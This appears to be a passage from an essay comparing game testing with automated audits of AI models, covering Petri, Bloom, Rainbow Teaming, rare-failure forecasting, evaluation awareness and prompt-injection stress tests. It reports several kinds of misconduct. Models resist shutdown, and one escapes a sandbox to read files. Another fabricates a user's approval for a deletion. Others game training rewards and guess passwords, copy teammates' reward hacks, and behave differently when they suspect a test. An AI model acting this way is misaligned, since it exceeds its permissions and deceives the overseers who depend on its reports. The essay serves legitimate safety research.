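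People have to decide whether whistleblowing by an AI agent is a fault, just as they have to decide whether a game is balanced. Anthropic thinks whistleblowing could sometimes prevent serious harm but is generally wrong for current models, which often see only part of the situation and misunderstand it.

### Measuring one behavior at a time

Petri's auditor adapts to what the target does, so its results don't show how often a behavior occurs. Agents that search games have the same problem, and one remedy is to measure frequency separately after the search. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Anthropic tool, which measures how often a behavior occurs when the researcher already has that behavior in mind.

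Bloom works in four stages. First, a model analyzes the description of the behavior. A second stage uses that analysis to write many detailed scenarios. An agent then runs each scenario with the target, simulating the user and the tools but never rewinding. In the last stage, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a second judge summarizes the whole set. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

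Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviors in 16 models: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when told to, resisting shutdown, and favoring themselves when judging. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each behavior in each model, or 19,200 in all, and say the project took a few days.

Bloom designs its scenarios to provoke the behavior being tested, so an elicitation rate of 10% doesn't mean that one user in ten will see it. Likewise, if none of 300 conversations shows the behavior, the 3/n upper limit of 1% applies only to conversations like Bloom's.

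To check the method, Gupta and colleagues used something close to planted bugs. They instructed a model to behave oddly, for example by becoming more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. Bloom then tested this version and the ordinary one without access to the instructions. It clearly separated the two versions for nine of ten quirks. The ordinary model showed the tenth quirk, self-promotion, about as often as the instructed version did.

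This is a good result, but Bloom's task was easier than BugGym's because Bloom was given the specific quirk to look for, while Buddy was given only a quest to play. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an audit would notice a fault that nobody had described.

The judge's scores also matched human scores fairly well. On 40 transcripts that people scored by hand, the rank correlation between their scores and Claude Opus 4.1's was 0.86 (1 would mean the same order). People and the model agreed most on very low and very high scores. Opus 4.1 probably did well partly because the team had adjusted the judge's instructions to fix mistakes that Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made.

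The choice of tester strongly affected the results. When Opus 4.1 acted out the scenarios for the cheerfulness quirk, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 6 points out of 10. When GPT-5 did, they differed by only 1. A low score can mean that the target behaves well or that the tester failed to provoke bad behavior.

Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a task is really complete, because its judge may not be able to tell. Riot and the other game companies can check such things with a program.

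### Which parts match

Most parts of game testing have a counterpart in an audit, though some are much weaker than others.

| Game testing | Automated audit | How well they match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing agent | Auditor model | Well, though the auditor also invents the surroundings |
| Oracle | Judge model | Well for oracles like Buddy's; there is nothing as reliable as a crash check |
| Planted bug | Secret instruction to behave oddly | Well |
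| Regression test | The same scenarios run on each new model | Fairly well, though answers vary from run to run |
| Coverage | A count of scenarios | Poorly, because there is no total |
| Triage | Scores that decide which transcripts people read first | Fairly well for ranking, poorly for merging duplicates |
| Repair | More training or new instructions | Poorly, because the effects are hard to confine |

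The first step of triage is to reproduce the fault, which often means estimating how frequently it occurs. Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times. Some scenarios nearly always provoked the behavior and some nearly never did, but in those in between, small differences in the conversation could change the result. One rerun of such a scenario without the fault is poor evidence that the fault is gone.

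Duplicate reports of bad behavior are harder to merge than duplicate crash reports because bad behavior leaves no stack trace. A model might lie about a deleted file in one transcript and about a failed test in another. The two lies could come from one fault or two, and nobody can settle which by finding the faulty line of code.

Game testing and agent audits are least alike in coverage. A 32-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^128 possible forms. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. EA could divide its test map into 25,000 places because position is an obvious way to group a game's states. Conversations have no such obvious grouping, and an agent's tasks add files, websites and other agents to what an audit has to cover.

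This makes average scores hard to interpret. Suppose 20 of Petri's first 111 scenarios give a model a chance to lie, and it lies in 10 of them. If each lie counts as 1 and everything else as 0, its average is 10/111, or 0.09. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, bringing the total to 181. If none of the new ones offers a chance to lie, the model's average falls to 0.055, even though it still lies in half the scenarios that give it a chance to. Anthropic calls the mix of scenarios "largely arbitrary" and says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

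### A grid for prompts

Auditors can create a denominator for measuring coverage by dividing possible attacks into a grid. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) did this by applying MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity method behind some of the ideas in RAID, to prompts that get a model to misbehave. Each box in the grid stands for a combination such as one category of risk and one style of attack, so ten of each would give 100 boxes.

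In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), each round begins when the program picks a prompt from the grid and, separately, a box to aim for. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit that box, and the program sends the result to the target. A judge model compares the target's answer with the answer to the prompt already in the box, and the program keeps whichever prompt led to the worse answer. A prompt about planning a crime may need only small changes to work for hacking, so progress in one box helps fill others.

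The method found hundreds of effective prompts in each of two other areas, question answering and cybersecurity. But it can fill every box in its grid and still miss a kind of risk that the grid leaves out. It also keeps only one prompt per box, which *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later version, identifies as a limit on diversity. If role-play prompts about hacking work for two unrelated reasons, the grid will keep an example of only one.

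### An audit in a 2026 system card

Anthropic's pre-release audits are now much larger than the first Petri study. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes about 4,100 sessions for each model it compares, based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. A judge scores every session on several dozen qualities, including ones unrelated to its topic, such as political propaganda in a conversation about personal finance.

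In some sessions, the target works on a real but isolated computer instead of using invented tools. Some scenarios continue actual sessions in which a model did something destructive or reckless. These resemble regression tests and feel much less artificial than invented scenarios.

The audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely report that it had finished a task. The audit is probably best suited to comparisons like this, because all the models face the same arbitrary mix of scenarios.

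The automated audit missed at least one problem that an outside partner caught. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a weakness in the partner's sandbox to read files that should have been off limits. The partner then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity because the model didn't hide what it did or change anything outside the test.

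The audit ran 4,100 sessions across 2,100 scenarios, or about two sessions per scenario. If it had included the partner's setup, and the model read the files in one of every 3,000 trials, two sessions would have had less than a 0.1% chance of revealing that behavior. A 95% chance would take about 9,000 sessions of that scenario alone, more than twice as many as in the whole audit.

Monitoring staff use of the model before release covers far more ordinary work. Anthropic's automated checks of this use found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they examined. In one case, a deletion required the user's approval, and the model fabricated a quotation in which the user gave it. Like the alarms in *New World*, this monitoring detects problems only after they have happened.

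Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. The model judged the draft accurate but noted that its list of blind spots didn't mention the thin coverage of some rare, serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions would be enough for some behaviors.

### Forecasting rare failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues try to learn more from each run that doesn't fail. The 3/n limit uses only whether each run failed. But a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write, so testers can calculate how likely it was to write a particular harmful answer. If that answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.35, the chance of the whole answer is less than one in a billion, which would take billions of samples to measure directly.

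They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability, p. Most queries have a tiny p, but the more queries people send, the larger the biggest p among them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

Researchers found that, for the riskiest queries, the highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the highest scores in a small sample and extended it to the number of queries expected after release.

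Suppose the largest p is 10^−9 among 100 queries and 10^−6 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, a factor of 1.5. The straight line implies that it will shrink by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | Largest chance of failure for any one query |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 |
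| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures, yet the forecast is that the first million queries will include one that fails about once in 60 tries. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to distinguish a remote risk from a likely one, but when the forecast is 1 in 10,000, the true risk could easily be 1 in 1,000.

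Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates, checking how well the line fits each time, and trying more natural queries. The method assumes that future queries will resemble past ones. A user who searches for a way to make the model fail, or copies one from a forum, breaks that assumption, much as players who share exploits do in games.

Language models are easier to test than games in one respect, which is that game testers rarely have anything like p. A game that didn't crash usually leaves no sign of how close it came to crashing.

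### Tests from real conversations

The quality of a forecast depends on its sample of queries, and the most natural source is what users have already asked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI has the new model rewrite the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations. This method follows an approach that OpenAI described in December 2025 in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*.

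The 2025 work found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched the web. A mistake in training had rewarded the model for using the browser whether or not it looked anything up. A researcher writing seed instructions would have had little reason to test for this, but ordinary questions exposed it.

Real conversations also let testers estimate the share of actual use in which a fault appears. But like the records behind King's agents, they can't cover anything new. If a new model can run a company's payroll, conversations with an older model that couldn't will contain few payroll tasks. Long agent tasks are also harder to replay, because as soon as the new model runs a command that the old one didn't, the tester has to supply a result that nobody recorded.

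### When the model recognizes the test

The most serious objection to applying lessons from game testing to AI agents is that a language model can notice that a situation looks staged and behave differently. A wall in *The Witness* or the goalie in *NHL 26* can't recognise a test and respond to it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik et al., 2025) argues that test results will remain informative only if testers allow for the possibility that a model understands its situation and reasons strategically about it.

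Anthropic has tried to make Petri's scenarios harder for models to recognize as tests. For *Petri 2.0*, it rewrote the seed instructions with more concrete detail and less obvious bait, and added a program that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Among Claude models, the median drop in how often a model said it was in a test was 21.7% with the new instructions, 37.2% with the checking program, and 47.3% with both. Much of the problem remained, and these figures count only suspicions the models stated.

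The changes hid the bait better, but as a side effect, some models never noticed it. Their scores for acting without permission fell partly because they had missed the opportunity. Game testers can be falsely reassured in the same way when a testing agent misses a broken door because it never reaches it.

Petri 3.0, the version Anthropic gave to Meridian Labs, has an add-on that tests a model with its real standing instructions and the real software around it. This should remove some cues that the setting is artificial. It would also mean an audit could find faults in that software, like those in Claude Code.

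Researchers can also look for suspicions that a model doesn't express. Anthropic had an investigator model examine readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity in each transcript. The readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

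An audit can understate or overstate the risk if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose an audit has 1,000 sessions. The model suspects a test in 430 of them and never misbehaves in those, but it misbehaves in 6 of the other 570. The overall rate is 0.6%, but the rate when the model suspects nothing is 1.1%. The gap would be wider if the model became suspicious mostly in the scenarios with the strongest temptation to misbehave. But a model might misbehave more in a test because it thinks the situation is fictional and nobody can get hurt, in which case the audit would overstate the risk.

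Gupta and colleagues used 150 conversations to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 favors itself. When they removed conversations with strong signs of test awareness, an unrealistic setup or an invalid test, the elicitation rate rose slightly. This suggests the model behaved somewhat better when it recognized the test, but the evidence is limited to one mild behavior in a 2025 model, and the filter also removed conversations that were flawed in other ways.

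### Testers that fall behind

A bot that can finish a game will still be able to finish it next year unless the designers change the game, but AI models keep improving, so last year's testers may be too weak to test this year's model.

Before Anthropic uses a training environment, it checks whether a model can earn the reward by cheating. These checks missed flaws in some of the computer-use environments used to train Mythos 5.1. Some had passed when older, less capable models tried them, but the new model found ways to cheat. Others dated from before Anthropic improved its checks, and nobody had checked them again. Some environments rewarded the model for guessing a password at a login screen, and it carried this habit over to other tasks. In a test designed to detect this behavior, every Claude model tried to guess the login details every time.

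Anthropic checked all its environments of this type and found that about half rewarded cheating or left room for it. It removed those environments from future training until it can improve them. It also found that weaker models discover more of these flaws when given much more computing time for each search.

Scores on attack tests can depend heavily on the tester. Shade, a program run by the security company Gray Swan, hides malicious instructions in material that a coding agent reads. It makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks.

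| Target, reasoning before it acts | Attempts that worked, older attacker | Attempts that worked, stronger attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Without an additional filter that inspects what the agent reads, Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5 against the older attacker and slightly less safe against the newer one. Anthropic regards the newer attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast, because it practices on the same scenarios used to score it. Even so, a good result against one attacker is a poor guide to how an agent would do against a better one.

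### Repairs that only pass the test

After a programmer fixes a hole in a game's wall, walking into that wall again is a good test of the repair. Repeating a failed test is less informative when the repair consists of training a model on examples of its own failure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that older Claude models trained on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas scored better on that test but did no better on separate audits.

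Less direct training worked better. When the team taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped.

Training on failures can also bring broader improvements. *Rainbow Teaming* reports that models trained on the prompts it found also resisted attacks they had not seen, without becoming less capable or helpful. Its prompts covered many risks and styles, which may have made it harder for the models to learn only the specific cases. Either way, developers need scenarios left out of training to find out whether a repair worked. Anthropic says its assessment of Mythos 5.1 avoided the prompts, tools and detailed scenario designs used in training, except where noted.

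### Agents that copy each other

Most audits examine one target at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, with plans published beforehand. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued to do so on new tasks.

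In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If 2% of agents cheat without an example to follow, and each agent works alongside eight others, about 15% would have at least one cheating neighbor from the start. An audit that tested agents one at a time would measure the 2% correctly but miss any later cheating among their neighbors.

Games also have faults that appear only in a full match and exploits that players teach each other. *Petri 2.0* includes scenarios in which several agents might collude, but Anthropic says its audit of Mythos 5.1 still had relatively thin coverage of groups of agents and of very long tasks. Testers could borrow the idea of a planted bug by putting one agent with instructions to cheat into a group and counting how many of the others copy it.
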